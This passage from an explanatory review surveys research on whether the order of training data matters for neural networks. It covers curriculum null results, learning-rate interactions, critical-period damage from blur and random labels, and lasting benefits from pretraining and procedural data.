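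Mordig and colleagues compared a random mixture of difficulties with four other orders: one level at a time, from easy to hard or from hard to easy, and a range of levels that widened from either the easy or the hard end. Every order had the same number of training steps, which for the chains meant about 49,000 training examples per run. The table shows the share of correct answers on chains of 11 to 18 steps after reinforcement learning.

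| Model | Before this training | Random mixture | Easy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

With 128 test problems at each of eight levels, chance alone would produce differences of a point or two. The other problems, orders and training methods showed no consistent advantage either, and the models' answers were about the same length whatever the order. If anything, the setup favoured the curriculum, because the easy-first runs repeated the last level and so spent a third of their training on five-step chains, against a fifth in the random mixture.

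Mordig and colleagues fixed the number of training steps and compared finished models, so they could have missed a curriculum that sped up learning without improving the final model. They also did not try schedules that adapt to the model's progress.

### Language models trained from scratch

Language models normally train for one pass through the data, which is unusual for image classifiers, so Wu and colleagues' exception for short training might apply to them. Elgaar and Amiri (2026) tested this in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* with Pythia, a family of language models designed for research. They trained models of 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on up to 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Each size had one run in random order and three in sorted orders, which ranked passages by the average age at which people learn the words in them,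 how common those words are, or the variety of verbs. They also trained a model with a billion parameters, but only in the random and verb-variety orders.

Elgaar and Amiri calculated 14 summary measures of the weights at each checkpoint and fitted a statistical model that assigns every checkpoint to one of five phases, so that they could compare the course of training. Runs in all four orders went through the same sequence of phases but spent different amounts of time in each. This supports the sceptics only modestly, because the analysis used only the smallest networks, and two networks can go through the same five broad phases but learn different things.

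The finished small models did differ by training order. In random-order runs of models with up to 160 million parameters, loss began to rise again late in training, and the output layer came to rely on a few dominant directions, a sign that the layer was too small for the task. The sorted runs mostly avoided this. On a grammar test about questions such as "what did she see", the verb-variety order beat random order by 12, 19 and 14 percentage points in the three smallest models. The lead fell to 1 point at 160 million parameters, and at 410 million random order was ahead by 1.5 points.

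Not every gap closed as models grew. In a test of the grammar of "only", the model trained in order of word frequency led random order by 12 points at 31 million parameters but trailed it by almost 15 at 410 million. Elgaar and Amiri repeated runs with different random seeds only for the two smallest sizes, so swings like this could be chance. The amount of training data per parameter also changed along with size. At 300 billion tokens, the smallest model had about 21,000 tokens per parameter and the 410-million model about 730, so the larger one was much further from the point at which small models deteriorate.

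The sorted runs also never returned to a common mixture of text. They ended on different passages from the random run, so a test right after training cannot separate a lasting effect of early training from the effect of the most recent data.

### Whether the difficulty scores were meaningful

If a curriculum uses a bad measure of difficulty, its order is effectively random, and its failure would be little evidence against curricula. The image scores do measure difficulty. Wu and colleagues compared six of them, computed with two kinds of network, and all six ranked the images similarly. Networks of similar design also learned the images in much the same sequence when the data came in random order. Scores based on a network's loss became useless only after very long training, probably because the network had by then memorised every image.

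This agreement also helps explain the null result. In ordinary training, networks already learned mostly easy images first, so easy-first order left the sequence in which they learned the images largely unchanged, while hard-first order altered it.

The number of steps in a reasoning problem is also a sound measure of difficulty, since untrained accuracy fell as the number rose. The Pile scores are less convincing because, although they correlate with the models' loss on each passage (0.62 to 0.76 on average), they also sort the text by source. For instance, the frequency order puts rare words first, so computer code comes at the beginning and much ordinary web text at the end. The Pythia experiments can therefore show that an order had an effect, but not that difficulty caused it.

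### Tasks that random order can already learn

Mordig and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter Llama model could solve 95% of one-step chains and 39% of five-step chains at the start, so a random mixture produced plenty of correct answers to reward from the first batch. Easy problems also made up a fixed share of that mixture throughout. Wang, Nichani and colleagues proved that in this situation, mixing short and long problems works about as well as putting them in order. The null result agrees with the theory of hard targets, but it doesn't cover cases where easy examples are extremely rare or the model can't solve any problems.

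Training order may also stop helping when a task is too hard. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024) analyses a toy network that has to separate noisy clusters of points. Easy-first order lowered the network's final loss and let it reach the best solution from a wider range of starting weights. At high noise this advantage disappeared, because the network could not find the informative directions within the training time under any order. The effect of a curriculum can therefore go undetected on a benchmark that is too hard or too easy.

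### How the learning rate can hide the effect

Most training runs lower the learning rate over time, so later examples move the parameters less. On the common cosine schedule, which falls from a peak to zero along half a cosine wave, the first tenth of training accounts for about 20% of the sum of the learning rates and the last tenth for about 0.16%. Changing the order of the data therefore also changes how much each example moves the parameters.

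Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of web text sorted from lowest to highest quality, which is not the same as easy to hard. At a constant learning rate, this order gave a clearly lower loss on high-quality text than random order did. The advantage shrank when the learning rate decayed for longer or ended lower.

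The benchmark scores changed in the same direction. With a standard learning rate decay at the end of training, the sorted order averaged 50.34 over eight tests and random order 50.56. Luo and colleagues then kept the learning rate constant and averaged the parameters of the last six checkpoints, which reduces noise much as decay does. The sorted order scored 50.95 and random order 49.94. When they also added a mild decay, to about a third of the peak rate, the sorted order scored 1.64 points higher than random order with standard decay.

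*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar interaction. Extra curated data in the last tenth of training gave the best score when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but slightly lowered the score under a cosine schedule.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports a larger set of experiments, in which the better of two training orders depended on the learning rate schedule. A 630-million-parameter model already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text was trained on 21 billion more, a tenth of them mathematics. Spreading the mathematics over a longer mixed period gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end if the learning rate fell throughout this stage, but a higher loss if the rate stayed constant. In all 19 sweeps, the best choice was to keep the rate high when the mathematics was introduced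 and lower it only during the last 10% to 40% of the period that contained it.

The best place for high-quality data is sometimes before the end of training. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) proposes testing a finished model on its training data to see which stretch it fits best. When the learning rate drops in sudden steps, that stretch can come well before the end, and putting high-quality data there gave the lowest validation loss.

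These findings mean that a null result under one learning-rate schedule may not hold under another. They are weaker evidence that early training has a lasting effect, because most of the gains came from giving good data more weight late in training.

The image experiments are open to the same criticism, since Wu and colleagues used cosine decay to zero for every order. One of their schedules showed the network only the easiest fifth of the images for the first 80% of training. Only about 1.3% of the summed learning rate was left when the other images were added, so this was a poor test of learning hard examples after easy ones. But decay cannot explain the whole null result, because other schedules brought in every image within the first tenth of training, while the rate was still near its peak, and they did no better than ordinary training.

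Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, calculated the best order of easy and hard examples for training a one-layer network. The network classifies inputs that contain relevant and irrelevant numbers. The irrelevant numbers are all zero in easy examples and have twice the variance of the relevant ones in hard examples. For very large inputs, a few equations describe the whole course of training, and they used control theory with these equations to find the order with the lowest final error.

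With a constant learning rate and no regularisation (a penalty that shrinks all the weights), the best order was easy, then hard, then easy again. Hard-first order made the network better at using the relevant numbers, easy-first order kept its weights on the irrelevant ones smaller, and the combined order balanced the two effects. With strong regularisation, hard-first order was best. But when Mignacco and Mori optimised the learning rate together with the order, easy-first order was best in every setting they tried, with a much lower error than any constant rate had achieved.

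In that joint solution, the learning rate drops sharply when the hard examples arrive, whereas Luo and colleagues recommend keeping it fairly high at the end. The difference makes sense because small steps limit the damage from noise, and the late data are noisy in the joint solution but clean in Luo and colleagues' setting. A falling rate may therefore suit an easy-first curriculum reasonably well, which makes the null results on images harder to dismiss.

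Mignacco and Mori also tried the easy-hard-easy order on a cluttered version of CIFAR-10 with a more realistic network, and it beat both easy-first and hard-first order. This is an easier test than beating a random mixture, the sceptics' usual baseline. But neither Wu and colleagues nor Mordig and colleagues tested a schedule that returns to easy examples at the end.

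## The view that early training does damage that later training cannot repair

In some experiments, a network that saw degraded data early in training ended up less accurate than one that never did, even after many passes through normal data. These results contradict sceptics about curricula, who expect a network to recover from a poor start if it trains long enough on the main objective.

The term "critical period" comes from biology. A kitten that has one eye covered early in life permanently loses vision in that eye, and an untreated cataract in infancy can do similar harm to a person. Biologists mostly attribute this to biochemical changes that make the brain less adaptable with age. Artificial neural networks have no such biochemistry, so their critical periods need another explanation.

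### Blurred images

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, simulated the effect of a cataract while training an image classifier on CIFAR-10. For the first part of training, they shrank each photograph from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. They then trained the network on sharp images for 160 epochs (passes through the data), the same number as a control network trained only on sharp images.

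The network recovered if the blur ended early. If it lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, final accuracy was much lower, with error up to three times the control's. Achille and colleagues also tried 40 epochs of blur at different points in training. The blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none when it began late.

The network recovered fully from two other disturbances, training on upside-down images and training with swapped class names. An upside-down photograph still has fine edges and textures, and swapped names require changes only in the last layer. Replacing the images with random noise did lasting harm, but less than blur did. Noise contains no information about photographs, but a network trained on blurred images learns that photographs have no fine structure. When the blur ended late, the filters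 in the first layer stayed smooth and never became able to detect fine detail.

Achille and colleagues found critical periods in several kinds of network, including one without convolutional filters. The effect was stronger in deeper networks.

### Restarting the learning rate

The blurred network trained on sharp images for as many epochs as its control, but at a lower learning rate, so it took much smaller steps on them. The rate started at 0.05 and fell by 3% every epoch, whether the images were blurred or sharp. It was down to 16% of its starting value after 60 epochs of blur, and to 5% after 100.

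Achille and colleagues tested whether the falling learning rate caused the critical period by repeating the experiment with a constant rate of 0.001. The critical period lasted longer but was still there, so a falling rate cannot be the whole cause. But 0.001 is a fiftieth of the original starting rate, and the falling schedule reached it only at about epoch 128. The experiment therefore did not test whether larger steps could have repaired the damage.

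Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, found that later training could largely repair the damage from early training on blurred images. He reproduced the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, then reset the learning rate to its initial value when the blur ended. This almost closed the gap with the control, and restarting at a higher learning rate gave better final accuracy. The reset completely closed the gap left by warm-starting, in which the network first trains on a small part of the data. Much of the damage from blur is therefore permanent only if training continues at the low learning rate it has usually reached when the blur ends.

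A restart may not repair everything. When Pawlak corrupted the images of only some classes, the networks later misclassified clean images from other classes as members of the corrupted ones. Such errors can go unnoticed if overall accuracy stays high.

### The rise and fall of Fisher information

To explain the timing, Achille and colleagues measured how strongly the network's output depended on its weights. Their measure was the trace of the Fisher information matrix:

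tr(F) = average of ‖∇ log p(y | x)‖²

Here x is a training image, y is a label sampled from the network's predicted probabilities, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. If the trace is large, small changes to the weights alter the predictions a lot.

Suppose a network has a single weight w and answers "yes" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Its Fisher information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at w = 0 and about 0.018 at w = 4. At w = 4 the network answers "yes" 98% of the time, and a small change in w barely changes that probability. So Fisher information can fall without the network losing what it has learned.

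In the image classifiers, Fisher information rose steeply during the first epochs and fell once accuracy began to level off, though accuracy continued to improve slightly. Sensitivity to a temporary period of blurred images rose and fell at about the same times. In a network that had trained on blurred images, Fisher information grew larger and stayed high after the blur ended.

Blur also concentrated the information in the top layers, whereas in normal training most of it was in the middle layers, which respond to shapes of intermediate size. If the blur ended early, some of the information moved back to the middle layers, but if it ended at epoch 100, the distribution hardly changed afterwards. Training on upside-down images produced much the same distribution as normal training.

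Achille and colleagues infer that a network forms its strong connections early and then loses the ability to rearrange them. They suggest that training passes through narrow, steep regions of the loss before reaching a wide valley, and that it cannot easily go back. They doubt that blur simply pushes the network into the basin of a bad solution, because the network would then either escape completely or stay trapped, but final accuracy declined smoothly as the blur lasted longer.

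The evidence for this mechanism is mostly that two curves rise and fall together, and many other quantities change at that stage of training. Pawlak's restarts also suggest that large enough steps can still rearrange the connections.

### Depth and competition

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) found critical periods in networks that lack most of their possible causes. A deep linear network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, with no nonlinear units. This is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, but the training equations are still nonlinear because the layers multiply one another.

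They first studied a network with two parallel pathways, like two eyes, whose outputs add up. Suppose the task is to reproduce one pattern of strength s, and the pathways currently contribute a and b. If each pathway has D layers with equal weights, gradient descent with very small steps gives

da/dt = D a^(2 − 2/D) (s − a − b)

and the same equation for b with the two letters exchanged. The last factor is the part of the pattern still to be learned, which the pathways compete to supply. The power of a determines how much a head start is worth.

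For example, suppose s = 1, both pathways start at 0.01, and the second is blocked until the first reaches 0.1. With one layer per pathway, both then grow at the same speed, and the second ends up supplying 45% of the pattern. With two layers, each grows in proportion to its size, and the second supplies 9%. With four layers, the larger pathway grows disproportionately fast, and the second supplies only 1.6%. Blocking a pathway after the pattern has been learned has no effect, because s − a − b is already zero.

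In simulations by Kleinman and colleagues with a constant learning rate, the effect of blocking one of a network's two four-layer pathways depended on when the block occurred. When they blocked one pathway for the first 150 epochs, the other learned everything. A block in the middle of training affected only the patterns that the network had not yet learned, and a late block had no noticeable effect.

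This trace is permanent but does not harm the main objective, because the combined output is correct either way. To study damage, Kleinman and colleagues used matrix completion, the task of filling in a table from some of its entries, as when a service predicts film ratings. This is possible if the table has low rank, meaning a few underlying patterns generate all of it. A deep linear network trained from small random weights tends to find a low-rank solution.

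In one set of experiments, networks filled in missing entries in tables of 100 rows and 100 columns, usually after seeing 2,000 entries. A three-layer network trained only on a rank-5 table filled it in almost perfectly. If it first trained for long enough on a different table of rank 10, it did worse on the rank-5 table, even after 30,000 further epochs. Patterns left over from the first table helped to fit the visible entries of the second, so reducing the training loss did not remove them, but they made the predictions for the hidden entries less accurate. With 3,000 or more visible entries, the leftover patterns no longer fit and the damage disappeared.

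A one-layer network showed no such damage, but only because it could never fill in hidden entries. Depth therefore made it possible to fill them in, and also made the damage possible.

The direction of the change also mattered. Starting with a rank-2 table did no harm, which is reassuring for curricula that go from simple to complex. But starting with only part of the final table harmed the deeper networks when the full set of visible entries was small. This may be a concern for the many curricula that also begin with a subset of the data.

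### Random labels

The most severe damage comes from first training a network on random labels. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) gave every training image a random label and added several copies of each image with some pixels blanked out and different random labels. They trained networks to memorise this data, then switched to the original images with the correct labels.

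Networks trained first on random labels and then on the correct ones fit the training data but generalised badly. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a ResNet-18 image classifier reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images whether it started from random weights or from weights trained on random labels. On new images, it scored 84.8% from the random weights and 56.0% from the pretrained ones. After the switch to correct labels, the pretrained weights moved only about a fifth of the length of the final weight vector, compared with 95% for the random weights. A small adjustment was enough for the memorising network to fit the correct labels, and after that the gradient was almost zero.

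More training of the same kind would do little, but Liu and colleagues removed the damage with ordinary additions to the training method. The additions were random crops and flips of the images (augmentation), a penalty on large weights, and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

| Training on correct labels | Accuracy from random weights | Accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|
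| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With weight penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With augmentation and weight penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The weight penalty keeps pushing the weights toward zero even when the network classifies every training image correctly, and augmentation keeps supplying new versions of the images. With all three additions, the weights shrank to less than a tenth of their size after training on random labels, so little of the memorising solution can have survived.

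Noise can have a similar effect. In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021), a network given the same kind of bad start fitted its training data perfectly but scored only 48% on new images. Further training with random errors added to the labels brought it within 1% of the accuracy of ordinary training. The errors kept the gradient from vanishing, which let the network leave the bad solution.

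Most image classifiers are already trained with augmentation, a weight penalty and momentum, so the 29-point loss shows what can happen in principle but is a poor estimate of the risk in a normal training run.

### A crumpled colour wheel

A small experiment with colours shows how a curriculum might do this kind of damage. A network learned to reproduce colours after passing them through a narrow middle layer, and extra loss terms pushed that layer towards arranging the colours as a wheel. Training began with only six colours: red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta. The other hues came next, followed by changes in brightness and saturation.

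In about a quarter of the runs, the wheel came out crumpled, with colours in the wrong order. Training on only six colours at first had allowed many arrangements, some of which had no sensible place for the colours added later. When the network trained on all the colours from the start, they formed a smooth sphere.

The curriculum was not the only possible cause. One of the loss terms held the first six colours in place after the opening phase, so later training could not freely correct a bad arrangement. Two others worked against each other, one pushing the colours apart in straight lines and the other pulling them back onto a sphere. The successful version also applied its loss terms differently. The experiment is a good example of a network settling early on an arrangement that later data does not fit, but it doesn't measure how often curricula cause this.

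### Harmful data and helpful signals

Blur and random labels are poor proxies for the temporary signals that engineers use. Blur hides features that the main objective needs, and random labels reward memorisation. A helpful signal is supposed to point towards needed features that the main objective reveals too faintly. The biased inputs that make sparse parity easy to learn are as unrepresentative of the final data as blurred photographs are, but they reveal which bits matter. The damage experiments give an idea of how large a lasting effect early training can have, but whether a particular signal's effect is harmful depends on what the signal teaches.

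In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) found that networks first trained on randomly labelled photographs learned faster on a separate set of images than networks starting from scratch. Although the labels were meaningless, the weights became aligned with the main ways in which the photographs varied. Later layers could become so specialised to the random labels that they hid this benefit.

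Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, argue that early blur can also help. They blurred all images at first and reduced the blur in steps over the first fifth of training. On CIFAR-10, this raised a ResNet-18's error rate on clean images from 5.2% to 6.9%, but lowered it on images with noise, fog and other corruptions from 25.0% to 18.8%.

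However, their method kept blurring a fifth of the images until the end of training, so the blur was not fully temporary. Blurring a fifth of the images throughout, with no special early phase, gave error rates of 6.2% on clean images and 18.0% on corrupted ones, almost the same as the full method's 6.6% and 17.6% in the same set of tests. Most of the benefit therefore came from the blur that remained.

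Raj and Gandhi trained a network on strongly blurred images for 20 epochs and then on only sharp images for 180 epochs, and its error on clean images was 20.2%. They attribute this to the network forgetting what it had learned from blurred images, but that doesn't explain its failures on sharp ones. The result looks more like critical-period damage, though the effect is surprisingly large for such a short period of blur.

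### Second languages

People who start a second language early usually learn it better than those who start late, and adults who move abroad rarely forget their first language. If learning itself causes critical periods, language models should show both patterns.

Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested this view with GPT-2 and RoBERTa models of about 130 million parameters each. Some models trained on German or Finnish and then on English, while others alternated between the two languages from the start. Both groups trained on the same total amount of each language. The models that started English late learned it as well as the alternating models or better, even after 48 passes through the first language. They also forgot most of their first language once training on it stopped.

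Constantinescu and colleagues found a critical period only when they added a penalty, after training on the first language, for changing the weights that mattered most to it, as measured by Fisher information. With the penalty, the models retained more of the first language but learned English much less well, and longer training did not close the gap. Restricting changes to important weights can therefore produce a critical period, but ordinary training did not restrict them enough to do so. The models also started English with a fresh optimiser, the part of the program that computes each weight update. If this also restored a high learning rate, it may have prevented the kind of damage that Pawlak repaired with a restart.

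Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, ran a similar experiment on recordings of adults talking to small children. They trained HuBERT, a model that learns from audio without transcripts, on Japanese or French for between 5,000 and 120,000 steps and then on English for 120,000. They then tested how well it distinguished similar English sounds, such as "dig" and "dog". Longer training on the first language generally led to better or equal results in English, whereas a critical period would have made them worse.

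But every model that had started with another language did worse in English than a model trained on English alone for 120,000 steps. The gap was largest after the shortest first-language training. It could be lasting harm from the first language, but poor training labels are a simpler explanation. HuBERT learns to predict labels produced by an earlier version of the model. In these runs, the model trained on the first language produced the labels for the English recordings, and a barely trained model would have produced poor ones. Koga and colleagues acknowledge that their training method may be responsible.

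*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) also reports worse English in language models that were first trained on other material, but the comparison models were trained on much more English.

A better-matched experiment found that early training left a lasting trace but did almost no damage. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, as happens to children adopted from abroad. Models switched from German to French soon lost their ability to recognize German. They ended with 93.6% accuracy in French, compared with 93.7% for models trained on French alone for the same total number of steps.

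When both kinds of model then trained on German, the ones with early German reached 70% accuracy in 14% fewer steps. Models that had started with English had little of this advantage, so it came mainly from the early German. The trace of early German was strongest in the lowest 4 of the 12 layers that process the sound, and swapping those layers with the ones from a French-only model reduced the advantage most. Plantinga and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after the warm-up, so a falling learning rate cannot have preserved the trace.

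As with blur, the early data had its most lasting effect on low-level features, but here those features were also useful for the second language. After the switch to French, the models reached 80% accuracy in 30% fewer steps than models that started from scratch.

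## The view that the lasting effect is the benefit

Researchers who study critical periods have shown that early training can have a lasting effect on a network. Others conclude that if there is going to be a lasting effect, engineers should choose a useful one. They design an early phase to produce that effect and want it to survive later training.

### Learning from images without labels

Before 2006, researchers found it very hard to train networks with more than a few layers. Several groups then found that deep networks did much better if each layer first learned on its own from unlabelled data. In one version, the first layer receives an image with some pixels blanked out and learns to reconstruct the original. The next layer does the same with the first layer's output, and so on. The engineers then make a hard switch, dropping the reconstruction loss (the auxiliary objective) and training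 the whole network on labelled examples.

In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues tried to explain why pretraining worked. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST's 60,000 training images, using up to 400 random seeds for each design. With pretraining, test error fell steadily as they increased the number of hidden layers from one to four. Without pretraining, error rose beyond two layers, and networks with five layers failed to learn the task.

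Erhan and colleagues tested whether pretraining helps only by giving the starting weights a better size. They drew each starting weight at random from the distribution of weights in a pretrained layer, which preserved the sizes but destroyed the relations between weights. With two hidden layers, the average error was 1.77% from ordinary random weights, 1.69% from the resampled weights and 1.37% after real pretraining. Weight size could therefore account for about a fifth of the gain. With one hidden layer, the resampled weights did worse than ordinary ones.

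Networks with several large layers ended up with higher training error but lower test error when they were pretrained, so a better fit to the training data does not explain the benefit. At the same training loss, pretrained networks had a lower loss on new images. The early phase mainly affected which solution a network found among the many that fit the training images.

Erhan and colleagues recorded each network's outputs on all the test images throughout training and projected them onto a two-dimensional map. Networks with and without pretraining started in separate regions and stayed there, although both were trained on the same loss once the labelled phase began. Erhan and colleagues concluded that pretraining puts a network in a different basin, where it stays during later training. They suggested that networks can switch basins more easily early in training because their weights are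 still small. As the weights grow, the network becomes more nonlinear and gradient descent can reach fewer regions.

A flat map of such long lists can mislead, and two regions can be far apart without higher error between them. Better evidence comes from an experiment with ten million distorted digits. Some networks were pretrained for 2.5 million updates without labels and then made 7.5 million with them, while others made all ten million with labels. The pretrained networks kept their advantage to the end. An ordinary penalty on large weights did not help with this much data, so pretraining had an effect that a standard regulariser could not provide.

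Pretraining could also do harm, raising the error of networks with small layers. This may be because a small layer can represent only the main ways in which images vary, and these do not always distinguish a 4 from a 9. Engineers can now train much deeper image classifiers, such as the 18-layer ResNet-18, from random weights, so they no longer need this kind of pretraining to make deep networks trainable.

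### Regularisation that stops early

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, found a lasting benefit from two much simpler methods, data augmentation and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Engineers usually apply both throughout training because they assume the methods work by changing which solutions have the lowest loss at the end.

The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Test error was about 5% with weight decay throughout, and still about 5% when they removed it after 100 epochs. When they started weight decay at epoch 50 instead, error was about 7%, even though these networks finished training on the same loss function as those with weight decay throughout. They also applied weight decay for only 50 epochs. Compared with no weight decay, this raised accuracy by 1.92 percentage points when the 50 epochs began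 at the start of training, 1.39 when they began at epoch 25, and 0.24 when they began at epoch 50.

The weights kept changing after weight decay ended, so Golatkar and colleagues infer that early weight decay guides the network into a region with many equally good solutions rather than to a single point.

As with blurred images, the falling learning rate complicates the result. At each step, weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the penalty. Its total pull on the weights therefore depends on the sum of the learning rates. The rate fell by 3% per epoch, so 78% of that sum came in the first 50 epochs and 95% in the first 100. Removing the penalty at epoch 100 took away only about a twentieth of its pull, so it should have changed little.

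But the schedule doesn't explain everything. The 50 epochs starting at epoch 25 have about twice the summed learning rate of the 50 starting at epoch 50, but brought almost six times the benefit. Golatkar and colleagues also got similar results when they cut the rate tenfold every 60 epochs and held it constant between cuts.

Timing mattered much less for data augmentation, which gave the same benefit whenever the 50 epochs took place. The argument for stopping regularisation early therefore applies mostly to weight decay.

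### Abstract data before language

The early phases described so far used the same images as the main task. More recent experiments begin with procedural data, which are sequences that a simple algorithm generates, with no natural-language content. One such algorithm simulates a stack, a memory in which one can only add an item to the top (push) or remove the top item (pop). A short example is:

push A, push B, pop, push C → C, A

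The pop removes B, the most recent addition, which leaves C on top of A. The model learns to predict the final contents from top to bottom. The symbols are arbitrary, so the model cannot rely on their meaning. In longer sequences, it has to match each pop with the push it cancels, much as a reader matches closing brackets with opening ones.

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared many tasks of this kind as a first stage for language models. For their larger experiments, they chose three that had worked well on smaller collections of text and code: removing duplicates from a list, sorting one, and merging two. They then measured how much ordinary data a model needed after this first stage to reach the same loss as a model that skipped the stage and trained on the full amount of ordinary data.

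| Main training data | Full amount, in tokens | Procedural tokens first | Share of the full amount needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 655 million | 2.1 million | 55% |
| Computer code with comments | 1 billion | 2.1 million | 67% |
| Mathematics problems | 1.6 billion | 10.4 million | 86% |

For web text, each procedural token replaced about 140 ordinary ones. When Jiang and colleagues kept all the ordinary data, adding 2.1 million procedural tokens (0.1% to 0.3% of the total) was enough to lower the final loss in all three domains. Adding more procedural data did not always help further.

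The savings in the table come from small models. Models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, trained on up to 10.5 billion tokens, also improved after a procedural stage.

The benefits also persisted after the models had trained further on specific language and coding tasks, which suggests that the procedural stage did more than help them reach the same loss sooner. In a separate test without further training, a 124-million-parameter code model that had gone through the procedural stage solved some of the short programming exercises in the MBPP benchmark. The same model without that stage solved none, even with 80 attempts at each.

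The benefit depends on the procedural task, and some tasks can lower later accuracy. In tests with two-layer transformers, learning to remove duplicates first raised accuracy on sorting from 82.7% to 93.5%, but it lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 44.6% on adding numbers written backwards. Training first on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change according to a fixed rule, raised accuracy on the same addition task to 91.0%.

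Some of the harm came from weights that engineers can reset. A transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. After the duplicate-removal stage, the small transformers could look up a value in a long list only 18.9% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues kept the attention layers and reset the other weights, accuracy rose to 88.9%. For web text, keeping the feed-forward layers worked better, reducing the ordinary data needed from 55% to 42% of the full amount.

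### Better answers without a lower loss

Jiang and colleagues judged the larger experiments mainly by the loss. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) found a benefit that did not appear in the loss. They trained language models with 135 and 360 million parameters on educational web text, with or without a first stage on the stack task, which added about 1% to the number of training tokens. They had tuned the learning rate and weight decay for the models without this stage, which gave those models a slight advantage.

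They then trained each model on about 20,000 questions that require several facts. For example, to name the mayor of the city where a writer was born, the model must first work out the city. The score, called F1, measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. If the correct answer is "New York City" and the model answers "New York", it scores 80 out of 100 because both of its words are right but one is missing.

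The table shows average scores for the smaller model on three sets of questions. The last column gives the best result when the stack stage came after the web text instead of before it.

| Question set | Web text only | Stack task first | Stack task last |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 38.10 | 41.99 | 37.93 |
| HotpotQA | 41.34 | 43.54 | 40.57 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 50.37 | 51.24 | 50.01 |

The first two columns show averages over three pretraining runs, each followed by three rounds of training on the questions. The models predicted web text about equally well with and without the stack stage. At 360 million parameters, the stack stage raised the scores on MuSiQue and HotpotQA but not on the third set, and the loss on web text was slightly higher. Shinnick and colleagues did only one pretraining run per condition at this size, so chance could explain small differences.

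The improvement was also narrow. Scores rose consistently on questions where each step depends on the previous answer, like the one about the mayor, but showed no clear gain on questions that combine separate facts, such as which of two people was born first.

The pattern was clearer on a synthetic task, in which the model receives the links of a ten-item ring in random order and must predict which item lies one to four links from a given starting point. Small transformers trained on the stack task and then on ordinary text learned to follow all four links almost perfectly, while those trained only on text still made errors on four links after the same amount of training on the ring task.

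Shinnick and colleagues changed the stack task to find out which part of it mattered. In one version, pop removed the oldest item instead of the newest, which turns the stack into a queue. The operations in the example would then give B, C. After this stage, the models predicted web text as well as the others did, but they answered questions worse than models with no abstract stage. A queue is easier because its final contents are always the most recent pushes, which a model can find by counting. That may explain why the models learned nothing useful from it, but it doesn't explain why they got worse at answering questions.

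Another version kept the stack but listed the remaining items in random order. It preserved most of the benefit, scoring close to the original on two question sets and a little lower on MuSiQue. Tracking what is still in memory therefore seems to matter more than listing it in the right order.

The researchers also tested whether the stack stage helps only by giving the weights a convenient size, as Erhan and colleagues had done for digits. They shuffled the trained values within each block of weights and then trained the network on the ring task. The shuffled network learned somewhat better than one starting from ordinary random weights, but much worse than one with the trained weights in their original places. This control had no language training between the stack stage and the ring task, so it does not show how much weight size contributes to the gains in question answering.

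### Why the stack task has to come first

Shinnick and colleagues got smaller gains when they inserted the stack stage a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the web text than when they put it first. Putting it at the end produced no gain. They conclude that early exposure is critical.

However, training on stacks last risks overwriting what the model has learned from text. At the learning rate used for the initial stage, it cut the MuSiQue score to 23.57, presumably for this reason. At a tenth of that rate the score was 37.93, almost the same as without stacks. Such small steps may have preserved the model's knowledge of language but taught it little about stacks. The experiment gives a good reason to put the stage first, but it doesn't prove that a model already trained on text could never acquire the same ability.

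The evidence that the benefit lasts is more direct. Shinnick and colleagues took copies of the 135-million-parameter models at several points during training on the 2.69 billion tokens of web text and trained each copy on the questions. The copies of models that had started with stacks did better at every point.

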